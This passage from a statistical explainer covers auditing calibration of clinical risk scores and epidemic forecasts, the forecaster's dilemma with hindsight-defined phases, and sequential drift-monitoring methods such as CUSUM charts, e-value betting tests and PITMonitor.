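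Correcting the forecasts for very sick patients would close the first gap but not the second, which may come from a missing input or from a training target that means different things for the two groups. Comparing the groups within pockets helps tell these cases apart.

Modenesi and colleagues applied this to a commercial algorithm for selecting patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues had shown in 2019 that the algorithm predicted patients' costs, not their health. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm understated Black patients' needs. Modenesi and colleagues used 48,784 synthetic patient-years that Obermeyer's team had released, and rescaled the commercial score to predict each patient's number of chronic conditions.

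The average prediction was 1.35 conditions and the average outcome was 1.36, so there was no detectable overall error. But all five forest pockets had errors. One pocket, a third of the total, contained patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions. Its mean residual was +0.78, with a joint interval from 0.68 to 0.88. In the four healthier pockets, the mean residual ranged from −0.19 to −0.72. The second set of pockets isolated the sickest 3% of patient-years, for which the score predicted 4.3 conditions and the actual average was 7.7.

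The mean residual was 0.65 higher for Black patients than for white patients. Part of this gap arises because 49% of Black patient-years were in the high-blood-pressure pocket, compared with 33% of white patient-years. If the other four pockets are treated as one, that difference accounts for roughly 0.2 of the 0.65. Most of the rest comes from differences between Black and white patients in the same pocket. In the high-blood-pressure pocket, the mean residual was 0.61 higher for Black patients, and the gap was also flagged in two other pockets.

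Changing the training target helped with both problems. Modenesi and colleagues fitted two otherwise similar models, one to costs and one to the number of conditions. The conditions model had no flagged error or gap in any pocket, although a small overall gap of 0.13 remained. An audit of the commercial score against costs would have missed the problem, because the score was roughly calibrated for costs in both groups. The data are synthetic, so the exact figures describe the released dataset, not the original patients.

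### Intensive care and chest X-rays

The second audit concerned APACHE IVa, a score that intensive care units use to predict hospital deaths. Researchers had already reported that it overstates mortality, and the audit was meant to find where. The test data contained 20,923 stays in 40 hospitals whose data had not been used to form the pockets.

| Pocket | Predicted mortality | Observed mortality | Mean residual in percentage points (joint interval) |
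|---|---|---|---|
| All stays | 11.0% | 8.1% | −2.9 (−4.8 to −0.9) |
| Mostly ventilated patients | 21.2% | 16.9% | −4.3 (−8.5 to −0.03) |
| Low risk | 5.4% | 2.4% | −3.0 (−4.2 to −1.9) |
| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% | −0.2 (−2.2 to 1.7) |

The low-risk pocket held half of the stays, and its predicted mortality was more than twice the observed rate. The moderate-risk pocket had almost the same average prediction but no detectable error, so a calibration curve that pooled the two would have averaged a large error with a negligible one. Reducing every prediction by about a quarter would correct the overall average, but it would lower the moderate-risk prediction to 4.2%, below the observed 5.4%, and leave the low-risk prediction at 4.0%, still much too high.

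The result for ventilated patients is less certain. Modenesi and colleagues added the analysis of mean residuals after examining the test data for gaps between groups, and the simulations suggest that hospital data need a stricter threshold. The overall and low-risk errors are still detected at that threshold, but the error for ventilated patients isn't. A fourth group, neurological patients, couldn't be tested because one hospital supplied more than a fifth of the group's stays.

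The analysis flagged no gap between Black and white patients, but the data allowed that comparison in only two broad segments. It could not test for gaps involving Hispanic patients because they were too concentrated in a few hospitals.

The third audit examined two chest X-ray classifiers that estimate the probability of fluid around the lung. After recalibration, both predicted an average of 4.0% on 9,241 test images, 3.9% of which were labeled as showing fluid. But their predictions were 23 and 28 percentage points too low in a group containing 3% of the images, and 5 and 8 points too high in another group, mostly images taken from front to back. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so some of the apparent error could be due to incorrect labels.

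Neither classifier had a flagged gap between women and men. But 53% of women's images and 41% of men's were in forest pockets where that gap was not tested, mostly because the pockets contained too few cases. In the pocket where predictions were far too low, the estimated shortfall was 12 points larger for women than for men, with a joint interval from 8 points smaller to 31 points larger.

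## Epidemic forecasts and regimes defined in hindsight

Epidemic forecasting has produced some of the largest public records of prediction intervals that failed in particular regimes. During the pandemic, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub worked with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to collect weekly forecasts from dozens of teams. The Hub combined them into an ensemble by taking the median of the teams' values for each quantile.

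*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly reported cases, made one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. About 97% were for individual counties. The paper compared the forecasts with a naive baseline that repeats the latest weekly count and takes its uncertainty from past errors. The ensemble beat this baseline on the weighted interval score for the nation, the states and the counties. Only six other models beat it for the states.

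The intervals were much less reliable. Only the LNQ-ens1 model had 95% intervals that covered at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic scale, and the lowest coverage of any model was 23%. No model's 50% intervals covered more than 36% of outcomes.

Coverage also varied greatly over time. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the state and territory counts, even for forecasts one week ahead. Coverage dropped below 50% again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 because of these repeated failures. In the last set of forecasts it published, most locations' counts fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

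### How weeks got their phase labels

To compare regimes, Lopez and colleagues divided each state's epidemic into four phases based on the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Cases tend to grow when it is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

For each week that a forecast was about, they took the reproduction number estimated for that Wednesday. Estimates changed as new data arrived, so they used the median of all the estimates available for the date. A week counted as increasing if the number had a 90% probability of being above 1, and as decreasing if it had a 90% probability of being below 1. The neighbouring phases determined the label of any week in between:

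- between two increasing phases, the week was increasing
- between two decreasing phases, it was decreasing
- between an increasing and a decreasing phase, it was a peak
- between a decreasing and an increasing phase, it was a nadir, or low point.

Nearly every model's coverage was highest in nadirs. Forecasts were generally too low when cases were increasing and too high when they were decreasing. Relative to the baseline's average score, most models scored worst when cases were increasing.

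Nobody could have assigned these labels when the forecasts came out. The reproduction number for a week depends on how infections developed in that week, which is largely what the forecast was meant to predict. The labels of uncertain weeks also depend on later events. Two weeks of level case counts are labelled a peak if cases then fall, but part of the increasing phase if cases rise again. The comparison of scores also adjusts for the number of cases reported in the target week, which is the outcome itself.

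Other evaluations also define phases in hindsight. The *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, defines the peak of an influenza season roughly as the period when the value is within 50% of its maximum, which is known only after the season. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) counted a week as a peak if its count was the highest within five weeks on either side. They found 159 peaks in state case counts, and forecasts made just before them tended to overshoot.

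### Influenza forecasts since 2021

The CDC also runs FluSight, a similar project for influenza, which has forecast weekly hospital admissions since the 2021–22 season. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) reports the coverage of the FluSight ensemble's 95% intervals.

| Forecast horizon | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
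| 1 week | 89.3% | 85.8% |
| 2 weeks | 86.1% | 81.6% |
| 3 weeks | 85.2% | 78.8% |
| 4 weeks | 83.3% | 77.9% |
| Worst single week, 1 week ahead | 75% | 29% |
| Worst single week, 4 weeks ahead | 62% | 15% |

In 2022–23, admissions rose steeply through October and November and peaked in early December. The worst one-week-ahead forecasts date from late November. One-week-ahead coverage reached at least 90% in 20 of the season's 31 weeks, a higher share than the previous season's 10 of 18. The lower average coverage in 2022–23 therefore came from a minority of weeks with very low coverage.

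Coverage has since improved. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the ensemble's state and territory forecasts in three seasons.

| Season | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 46.3% | 81.2% |
| 2023–24 | 50.7% | 92.1% |
| 2024–25 | 61.3% | 91.4% |

Interval coverage can drop in particular weeks. The CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* found the lowest coverage on 30 December 2023, when admissions peaked. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* reports that 90% intervals often had close to 90% coverage, but coverage for influenza dropped in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected.

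In the 2024–25 influenza figures for the United States, the 50% intervals covered too many outcomes and the 95% intervals too few. This pattern hints at separate regimes, and finding it doesn't require labelling any week. Model A, which has calm and volatile regimes, shows the same pattern, with 50% intervals that cover 54% of outcomes and 95% intervals that cover 94%. Intervals that are too wide in quiet weeks and too narrow in turbulent ones could explain the influenza figures, but so could a distribution with the wrong shape in every week.

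### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that the public tends to judge forecasts only after an extreme event. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, the media attributed superior ability to the economists who had predicted it. But selecting cases by their outcome makes even an ideal forecaster look wrong.

Suppose each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and noise, and the two are independent standard normal variables. The forecaster knows the predictable part, uses it as the point forecast and issues an interval of ±1.645 around it. The interval is correct and covers 90% of outcomes.

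Among cases with an outcome of 3, the predictable part and the noise each contribute 1.5 on average, because they have the same distribution. The average forecast and the average residual are therefore both 1.5. The residuals vary around this average with a standard deviation of √½, or about 0.71. An outcome is inside the interval if its residual is no more than 1.645, which is only 0.2 standard deviations above the average. The correct 90% interval therefore covers only about 58% of these outcomes, and nearly all the others lie above it.

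In general, the expected residual equals the outcome's distance from its long-run mean multiplied by the noise's share of total variance. If noise made up 10% of the variance instead of half, the expected residual for an outcome of 3 would be 0.3, and coverage would be 84%. The dilemma is therefore most serious when outcomes are hard to predict.

Selecting cases by forecast avoids the bias that comes from selecting them by outcome. When the forecaster predicts 3, the outcome is 3 on average and the interval covers 90% of outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) recommends grouping by forecast for supermarket sales, where the bias from grouping by outcome is easy to see. Expected sales are always above zero, so every forecast for an item that sold nothing was too high. Grouping by forecast involves the same trade-off as choosing the bins of a calibration curve.

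Scoring forecasts only on cases selected by outcome can also favor bad forecasters. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with a variance of 1, and two-thirds of that variance was noise. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, the unconditional forecaster always predicted the long-run mean, and the extremist added 2.5 to every perfect forecast.

| Forecaster | MAE, all cases | MAE, highest 5% of outcomes |
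|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. The CRPS, a proper score, gives the same misleading ranking when computed only on those cases.

In July 2021, a model called Karlen-pypm was the only one at the COVID-19 Forecast Hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave waned, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. An evaluation limited to the growth phase would have ranked it first. Ray and colleagues found that ensembles weighted by recent performance suffered from such reversals, because they gave a model more weight just as its forecasts got worse.

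Lerch and colleagues recommend weighting the thresholds in the CRPS, instead of selecting cases, to emphasise large outcomes without rewarding extremists. A weighted version can add up the Brier scores for high thresholds only, such as those above 1.64. It still includes every forecast, so the extremist is also penalised for false alarms on ordinary days. The perfect forecaster then scores 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

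### Phase labels and an ideal forecaster

Grouping weeks by epidemic phase also selects them by outcome, though less drastically than picking only extreme cases. The same example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the outcome is the change in an epidemic's growth, and a week is labelled "growing" if the outcome is above 1, "falling" if it is below −1 and "stable" otherwise. The forecaster still knows everything that can be predicted and issues correct intervals.

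| | Falling | Stable | Growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weeks | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| Mean residual | −0.92 | 0 | +0.92 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 82% | 97% | 82% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 91% | 99% | 91% |

This ideal forecaster appears to have the faults that Lopez and colleagues found. Its forecasts are too low when counts are growing and too high when they are falling, and its intervals do best when counts change little. Those patterns are therefore weak evidence that the COVID-19 models handled growth badly. The overshoot that Ray and colleagues found near peaks is also weak evidence. By definition, none of the five weeks after a peak has a higher count than the peak, so even an ideal forecaster would tend to overshoot in those weeks.

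Defining phases in hindsight can lower a calibrated model's coverage only so far, so the size of a shortfall is more informative than its direction. A calibrated model's 95% intervals miss 5% of all outcomes. Even if every miss fell in a phase with 24% of the weeks, the miss rate there would be 5%/24%, or 21%, so long-run coverage in that phase couldn't be below 79%. Hindsight could push coverage below 50% only in a phase with less than 10% of the forecasts. If a model's 95% intervals covered 60% of outcomes in a phase that made up a quarter of the record, the intervals would have to be at fault, unless the shortfall came from sampling error.

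The overall coverage figures don't depend on which weeks are labeled as growth or another phase. The 50% intervals that covered at most 36% of COVID-19 outcomes were too narrow over the whole period.

### Bad weeks in many states

Coverage by date doesn't use phase labels either, since the date of a forecast is known when it comes out. But people notice the worst dates only afterwards, and intervals for different states often miss on the same dates. An analyst needs to allow for both before treating a bad week as evidence of faulty intervals.

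If the 52 jurisdictions in the influenza forecasts were independent and the intervals correct, the worst of 31 weeks would typically have coverage of about 88%, and the observed 29% would be practically impossible. But a new variant or an early season affects many states at once. If the forecast errors are normally distributed and half of their variance comes from a national shock shared by every state, coverage as low as 29% would occur about once in 1,100 weeks. If the shock accounts for 80% of the variance, such low coverage would occur about once in 75 weeks, so one such week in a season wouldn't be very surprising.

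The strength of these shocks is uncertain. Lopez and colleagues found that the COVID-19 ensemble's relative scores were similar in nearby states, with a spatial correlation (Moran's I) of 0.36. That figure uses scores averaged over the whole period, so it doesn't measure the correlation between misses in a particular week.

Average coverage over a season is more robust. In the most extreme case, where all the states hit or miss together, 31 weeks of one-week-ahead forecasts would amount to only 31 observations. The standard error would then be 3.9 percentage points, and the 9.2-point shortfall in 2022–23 would still be more than two standard errors. The 5.7-point shortfall over 18 weeks in 2021–22 would be only about one standard error. Weaker shared shocks would reduce both standard errors and so strengthen both results.

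For COVID-19, the repeated failures matter more than any single date. A calibrated model can have weeks in which half or more of the states fall outside their 95% intervals, but in the long run these can be at most 10% of weeks, because half the states falling outside in 10% of weeks already accounts for all the misses that 95% intervals allow. The ensemble had such failures in three separate waves, and its overall coverage was also low.

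These failures coincided with growth almost by definition, because a week in which most states exceed their upper limits is one of unexpectedly fast growth. The evidence shows that the intervals allowed too little for such surges. This is a fault even if nobody could have predicted when the surges would start, because the intervals issued beforehand should have been wider to reflect that uncertainty.

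### Regimes known when the forecast is issued

A fairer test groups forecasts using only information available on the day each one came out. If the intervals are correct given everything the forecaster knew, their coverage is right in any group defined from that knowledge. Low coverage in a group defined by other available information, like the VIX reading in the finance study, shows that the model should have used that information.

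The simplest such grouping is by predicted direction. Lopez and colleagues also classed a forecast as increasing if its whole 50% interval was above the latest weekly count, decreasing if it was below, and stable or uncertain otherwise. They used these classes to study whether models got the direction right. Increasing forecasts were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks, so many models predicted growth just as it was ending. Interval coverage within each class would be a fair test of calibration, but each model sorts the weeks differently, so two models' results for "increasing" forecasts may come from different weeks. Most forecasts were also stable or uncertain, which leaves less data for the other classes.

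Grouping forecasts by the recent trend gives every model the same groups. An analyst could call an epidemic growing if reported cases had risen for two weeks, or use the reproduction number as estimated on the forecast date. However, the groups lag at turning points. Forecasts made in the first two weeks of a wave, which are especially likely to be too low, go into the quiet group. Those made just after the peak, which are likely to be too high, still count as growth. Mixing them with forecasts from the rest of the growth phase, which tend to be too low, brings the growth group's average residual closer to zero and can hide both errors, although coverage would still reveal them.

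Labels based on recent trends also require an archive of the data as they stood when each forecast was made, because health agencies revise their counts, sometimes by a lot. In February 2021, Ohio's reported deaths included a large spike, and a revision a week later spread those deaths over earlier dates. A label calculated from the revised series would use information that no forecaster had. Ray and colleagues train their ensembles only on data available in real time because revisions can greatly change which models appear to be best.

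Announced policies can define regimes without this delay. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) followed ten weeks of forecasts in autumn 2020 in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. When German cases levelled off in early November, after a partial lockdown and a change in testing, many models and the ensemble overshot. A method based on human judgement adapted faster because it could take the new restrictions into account before they affected the data. The two weeks after new restrictions would be a valid group, but the study contains very few such periods.

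That shortage affects every regime that comes in waves. The COVID-19 evaluation has thousands of counties but only a handful of national waves, and an influenza season may add just one. Adding counties makes the coverage estimate for each wave more precise but doesn't show how the next wave will differ. Bracher and colleagues registered their evaluation plan four days before the first forecasts. Registering regime definitions in advance as well would prevent analysts from trying several and reporting the one with the most striking result, but the evaluation would still have the same small number of waves.

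Forecasters can use information available in real time to improve intervals as well as test them. Ray and colleagues suggest letting each model's weight in an ensemble depend on recent trends, giving models more weight in conditions where they have done well. They note that similar earlier work on influenza used several years of data. Frutos and colleagues tried a simpler approach, weighting models by their scores over the previous two, four or six weeks. For states and territories, the 95% intervals from all six versions had coverage closer to 95% than those from the unweighted ensemble in each of the three seasons. In 2024–25, they covered between 93.4% and 94.9% of outcomes, compared with 91.4% for the unweighted ensemble. But the version with the best overall score changed from season to season, and some did not beat the unweighted ensemble in every season.

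An analyst who still wants results by epidemic phase can keep the hindsight labels and change the benchmark. To do this, the analyst simulates many possible epidemics from the model's own forecasts, labels the phases of each one by the same rule and calculates coverage in each phase. The analyst then compares actual coverage with the simulated coverage, which shows what to expect if the forecasts are right and may be 91% instead of 95%. The simulation needs to reproduce how errors are related across weeks and states. The Hub's forecasts consist of separate quantiles for each place and week, so the analyst would have to make assumptions about those relationships.

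## Monitoring calibration as outcomes arrive

As new outcomes arrive each day for a deployed model, an analyst has to keep deciding whether the latest results are bad enough to act on. Waiting for more outcomes makes the decision more reliable, but if the model is faulty, people rely on it for longer.

### Rolling windows

A rolling window limits a check to the most recent outcomes, such as the last 400, and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. Without one, the check can miss a recent failure because years of good forecasts outweigh it.

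A longer window gives a less noisy estimate of coverage but is slower to reflect a change. Suppose the coverage of a model's 90% intervals is correct until it suddenly drops, and an alarm sounds when coverage in the window is two standard errors below 90%. The table shows how many forecasts must follow the drop before expected coverage in the window reaches that limit, assuming independent outcomes.

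| Window | Alarm limit | Delay if coverage drops to 80% | Delay if coverage drops to 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 forecasts | 84% | 60 | Never |
| 400 forecasts | 87% | 120 | 400 |
| 1,600 forecasts | 88.5% | 240 | 800 |

The shortest window detects a large drop soonest, but it detects the small drop only by chance. Even when every forecast in the window comes from after the small drop, the expected coverage is 87%, which is above the window's alarm limit.

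In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) used rolling windows to monitor a model that predicted whether hospitalised COVID-19 patients in New York would survive for 28 days. Survival rose from 77% among early patients to 89% among later ones, so the original model became too pessimistic, and its average calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.119. Its ability to rank patients hardly changed. The chance that it gave a random survivor a better prognosis than a random patient who died went from 77% to 76%. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) describe the same pattern in models of acute kidney injury over nine years. A hospital that monitored only the ranking would have missed the loss of calibration in both cases.

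Levy and colleagues computed the calibration error over a window of the latest 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time, and recalibrated the model whenever the error exceeded 0.03. This reduced the overall error to 0.016. Correcting only the calibration intercept reduced it almost as much, to 0.021. The window covered about eight weeks of admissions on average, and longer between waves, when there were fewer patients.

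### A test every day

An analyst who runs a 5% test every day on a model that never changes will get a false alarm on about 18 days a year. If the tests were independent, the chance of a year without a false alarm would be less than one in 100 million. Tests on rolling windows aren't independent, because today's window shares most of its data with yesterday's, so the false alarms come in runs but still average about 18 days a year.

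Any test with a fixed 5% threshold will give a false alarm if the analyst repeats it for long enough, even if each test uses all the data since deployment. A Bonferroni correction for 365 daily tests would raise the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.8, which would make faults harder to detect, and it would cover only one year.

### The calibration CUSUM chart

Factories have used cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts since the 1950s to detect small, lasting changes in a process. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, adapted them to forecasts of events. The analyst first chooses a specific kind of miscalibration to look for, such as true odds that are twice the stated odds. Each outcome then adds a log likelihood ratio to a running total:

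W = ln(probability of the outcome if the model is miscalibrated in that way / probability of the outcome if the model is calibrated)

S = max(0, previous S + W)

Suppose the forecast probability is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Doubling the odds gives a probability of 33%. If the event happens, W is ln(0.333/0.2) = 0.51. If it doesn't, W is ln(0.667/0.8) = −0.18. If five such forecasts are followed in turn by an event, two non-events and two more events, S takes the values 0.51, 0.33, 0.15, 0.66 and 1.17. W is negative on average for a calibrated model, so S keeps returning to zero, but if the true odds are double the forecast odds, W is positive on average and S climbs.

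The chart signals when S exceeds a control limit set by simulation. At each step, the simulation draws 5,000 sets of outcomes from the model's forecast probabilities and updates S for each set. The limit is the value that a small share of the simulated S values, such as 0.5%, exceed. Only the sets that stayed below the limit continue to the next step, so a calibrated model has the same 0.5% chance of a false alarm at every step. At that rate, false alarms occur once every 200 steps on average, or about twice a year with daily forecasts.

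In Franck and colleagues' simulations, the chart ran for an average of 205 to 234 steps before giving a false alarm for a calibrated model. When the true odds were double the stated odds, it signalled after an average of 37 steps with one forecast per step and 20 steps with three forecasts per step.

They also tested the chart on a neural network that estimated the probability that a picture showed a vehicle rather than an animal. Neither the network's training data nor its recalibration data contained birds or aeroplanes. The first 3,500 monitored pictures also contained none, and the chart stayed below its limit. From picture 3,501, half showed birds or aeroplanes, and the chart signalled at picture 3,533. The limit in this test was strict, allowing one false alarm per 100,000 pictures.

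That chart was designed to detect overconfidence, with a calibration slope of 0.5. A chart for doubled odds also signalled, but charts for halved odds and for underconfidence didn't. An analyst who doesn't know what kind of miscalibration to expect can run all four charts, but needs stricter limits to keep the overall false alarm rate the same. The simulations were also favourable to the method, because each chart was designed to detect exactly the fault that was present.

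### Betting against the model

A CUSUM chart controls how often false alarms happen, but it will eventually raise one. E-values can limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. You can think of it as the payout from a one-unit bet against the hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true.

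For example, someone who suspects that a model's 90% intervals miss 20% of outcomes could accept a bet that pays 0.2/0.1 = 2 for a miss and 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 for a hit, per unit staked. If the intervals do cover 90% of outcomes, the expected payout is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.8/0.9) = 1. The bettor starts with one unit and stakes everything on each forecast, so the capital is the product of the payouts so far.

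If the intervals are correct, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the chance were higher, a bettor who stopped at 20 would have an expected capital above the starting value of 1, which is impossible at fair odds. The analyst can check the capital after every outcome and reject the hypothesis that the intervals are correct as soon as the capital reaches 20. If the true miss rate is 20%, reaching 20 takes about 67 forecasts.

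The logarithm of each payout is the same kind of quantity as W in the CUSUM chart, but the chart never lets its total fall below zero. This is like topping the bettor's capital back up to one unit whenever it would fall lower, and it helps when a fault appears late. Without the top-ups, the bettor in the example would typically have only 0.025 units left after 100 forecasts with correct intervals, and a rise in the miss rate to 20% would then take about 150 forecasts to detect instead of 67. But the top-ups also remove the limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm.

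*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) tests calibration by betting on PIT values, which show where each outcome fell in its forecast distribution. The method fits a curve to the histogram of past PIT values, and the payout is the height of that curve at the next PIT value. If forecasts have been too narrow, the curve is U-shaped and another outcome in either tail pays more than 1. If PIT values are evenly spread, the expected payout is exactly 1 whatever the curve. In simulations with 360 forecasts, this method detected faults about as often as conventional tests that allow only one look at the data.

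Arnold and colleagues applied the betting test to forecasts for 22 German weather stations from 2009 to early 2014. For day-ahead wind gusts at Schwerin, the capital had exceeded 10 million at the end of 2011 but finished close to zero, and the final PIT histogram looks almost flat. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction around the end of 2011, and the bettor lost the earlier gains by still betting on the old pattern. A fall in capital therefore doesn't mean that a model has become calibrated.

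The Schwerin case was one of 198 combinations of station, weather variable and lead time, and it was highlighted because its result was striking. Even after a correction for 198 tests, the chance that calibrated forecasts would produce such a result is at most about one in 50,000.

These tests don't require independent data, but they do require each forecast's probabilities to be correct given what happened before. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) therefore uses e-values for a robot's successive position estimates, since neighbouring estimates share most of their information. The condition is stricter than correct marginal coverage, so 90% intervals whose misses cluster in volatile periods can fail even if their long-run coverage is exactly 90%.

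### Miscalibrated or changed

A model can be miscalibrated without having changed. If its 90% intervals have always covered 87% of outcomes, a test of calibration will eventually reject it, but a test for change shouldn't. Almost every real model has some small, permanent fault, so a test of perfect calibration will usually raise an alarm if it runs long enough. A test for change is more useful when users already know about and accept a fault. It can also raise an alarm when calibration improves.

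*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) applies both kinds of test to models that predict which American mortgage borrowers will repay early. Falling interest rates can cause a wave of early repayments without changing which borrowers are most likely to repay. Xu therefore takes the number of early repayments each month as given and tests only how well the models predicted which loans would be repaid early. This removes the calibration intercept and leaves the slope.

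One test checked for evidence that the slope was below a tolerated minimum of 0.646. From January 2016 to August 2025, the test never reached its threshold, either for a model frozen in 2015 or for one retrained every January. A second test, for changes in the slope, signalled a fall for the frozen model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained model in August 2019. In simulations with a constant slope, this second test gave a false alarm in only 2% to 4% of runs of the same length. Although the frozen model's slope had changed, it averaged 0.76 over the whole period, well within the tolerance.

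### How PITMonitor works

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, introduced PITMonitor, which uses e-values to test whether the distribution of PIT values has changed. It doesn't need an initial period of known good forecasts. Each new outcome goes through four steps:

1. **Rank the PIT value.** PITMonitor compares the new PIT value with all the earlier ones. If it is the 97th lowest of 100, the method draws a random number between 0.96 and 0.97. When nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so these numbers are evenly spread between 0 and 1 even if the model is miscalibrated.
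2. **Bet on the next number.** A histogram of the earlier numbers, with 100 bins in Farran's tests, sets the payout e. If recent numbers have concentrated in a few bins, another number in those bins pays more than 1.
3. **Combine the possible start times.** Nobody knows in advance when a change will happen, so PITMonitor divides one unit of capital among bettors who start at different times. The bettor who starts at time t gets 1/(t(t + 1)), so the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1.
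4. **Check the total.** The combined capital of everyone who has started is M = e × (previous M + 1/(t(t + 1))). An alarm sounds when M reaches 20.

If the PIT values come independently from one unchanging distribution, each bettor's expected capital never rises. The expected total therefore never rises either, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

Dividing the capital among bettors who start at different times solves the problem of a single bettor losing everything before the change, but those who start late get very little. A bettor who starts at the 2,501st outcome has to multiply their share by about 125 million to trigger an alarm alone. The evidence also weakens over time, because outcomes from after the change join the set used for ranking and soon look normal. PITMonitor may therefore never detect a change that comes after a long stable period and is too small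 to trigger an alarm fairly quickly.

The guarantee also depends on the PIT values being independent. In model A from the first section, the volatile regime produces more extreme PIT values than the calm one. If volatile days come in clusters, PITMonitor could flag each cluster as a change, even though the model and the two regimes have not changed.

### Ten thousand simulated streams

Farran compared PITMonitor with seven standard drift detectors on 10,000 simulated data streams. Each stream had 2,500 cases before the drift began and 2,500 after. The drift was abrupt, gradual over 500 cases, or local, meaning it started in part of the input space and expanded in abrupt stages. The table shows five of the eight methods. The delay is the average number of cases between the start of the drift and the alarm, counting only streams in which the method detected the drift.

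| Method | False alarms | Detected (abrupt / gradual / local) | Delay (abrupt / gradual / local) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% / 96.2% / 96.2% | 77 / 189 / 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% / 99.1% / 99.1% | 27 / 27 / 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0% / 94.0% / 52.5% | 60 / 168 / 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8% / 90.0% / 22.0% | 405 / 666 / 2,050 |
| KSWIN | 97.1% | 2.9% / 2.8% / 2.8% | 16 / 172 / 656 |

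Each method stops at its first alarm, so a stream with a false alarm before the drift can't also count as a detection. In most rows, the false alarm and detection rates add up to 100%, which means every stream produced an alarm. PITMonitor detected the drift in every stream where it hadn't already given a false alarm, so the other 3.8% of streams had false alarms rather than missed drifts. KSWIN's detection rate is only 2.9% because it usually stopped too early, so the rate is weak evidence about its sensitivity to drift. HDDM_A and DDM did miss many local drifts, since their rates add up to only 58.5% and 31.2%.

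ADWIN was better than PITMonitor on every measure in the table. It keeps a window of recent data and shortens it when the older and newer parts differ too much. But its limit on false alarms applies to one window at a time, so the chance of a false alarm grows as the stream gets longer. Its 0.9% false alarm rate is an estimate for 2,500 stable cases, while PITMonitor's 5% limit holds however long monitoring continues.

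The simulated drifts also suited ADWIN, which Farran ran on the model's errors, because they quickly made the point forecasts worse. If a model's point forecasts stayed equally accurate but its stated uncertainty became too small, its errors wouldn't change, but its PIT values would cluster near 0 and 1, and PITMonitor could detect the change. The benchmark didn't include this kind of fault. Farran suggests running PITMonitor alongside a faster detector based on residuals.

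### Why a local failure takes so long to find

The local drift expanded in three stages spread evenly over the 2,500 cases, and PITMonitor raised its alarm, on average, after the last stage. By then, the model had been failing in part of the input space for nearly 2,000 cases. In the early stages, most cases were still normal and diluted the evidence from those affected by the drift.

A calculation shows how strong this dilution can be. Suppose a model's 90% intervals cover 90% of outcomes in every regime until coverage in one regime falls to 66%. A bettor who knows the new miss rate tests coverage for all cases together or for that regime alone. The last column of the table assumes that the analyst monitors ten segments and raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 200 to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%.

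| Regime's share of cases | All cases together | Regime alone | Regime as one of ten segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 265 cases | 71 cases | 125 cases |
| 5% | 3,900 cases | 280 cases | 500 cases |

The numbers include all the model's cases, even those outside the regime. For the smaller regime, monitoring ten segments separately detects the fault almost eight times sooner than monitoring all cases together, even with the higher threshold, but only if one of the segments matches the regime.

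PITMonitor also estimates when the change began. This estimate was off by an average of 1 case for abrupt drift and 7 for gradual drift. For local drift it was off by 1,839, because the method picks out the strongest change, which came in a later stage. In this case, an analyst who used the estimated date to look for a cause would search records from the wrong period.

### Outcomes that arrive late

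None of these methods can use an outcome before it is known. Levy and colleagues had to wait 28 days to learn whether a patient had survived, during which their hospitals admitted about 1,000 COVID-19 patients on average. Any delay in detecting a fault adds to this wait. Levy and colleagues accounted for this wait in their tests and found that evaluations that ignore it are too optimistic.

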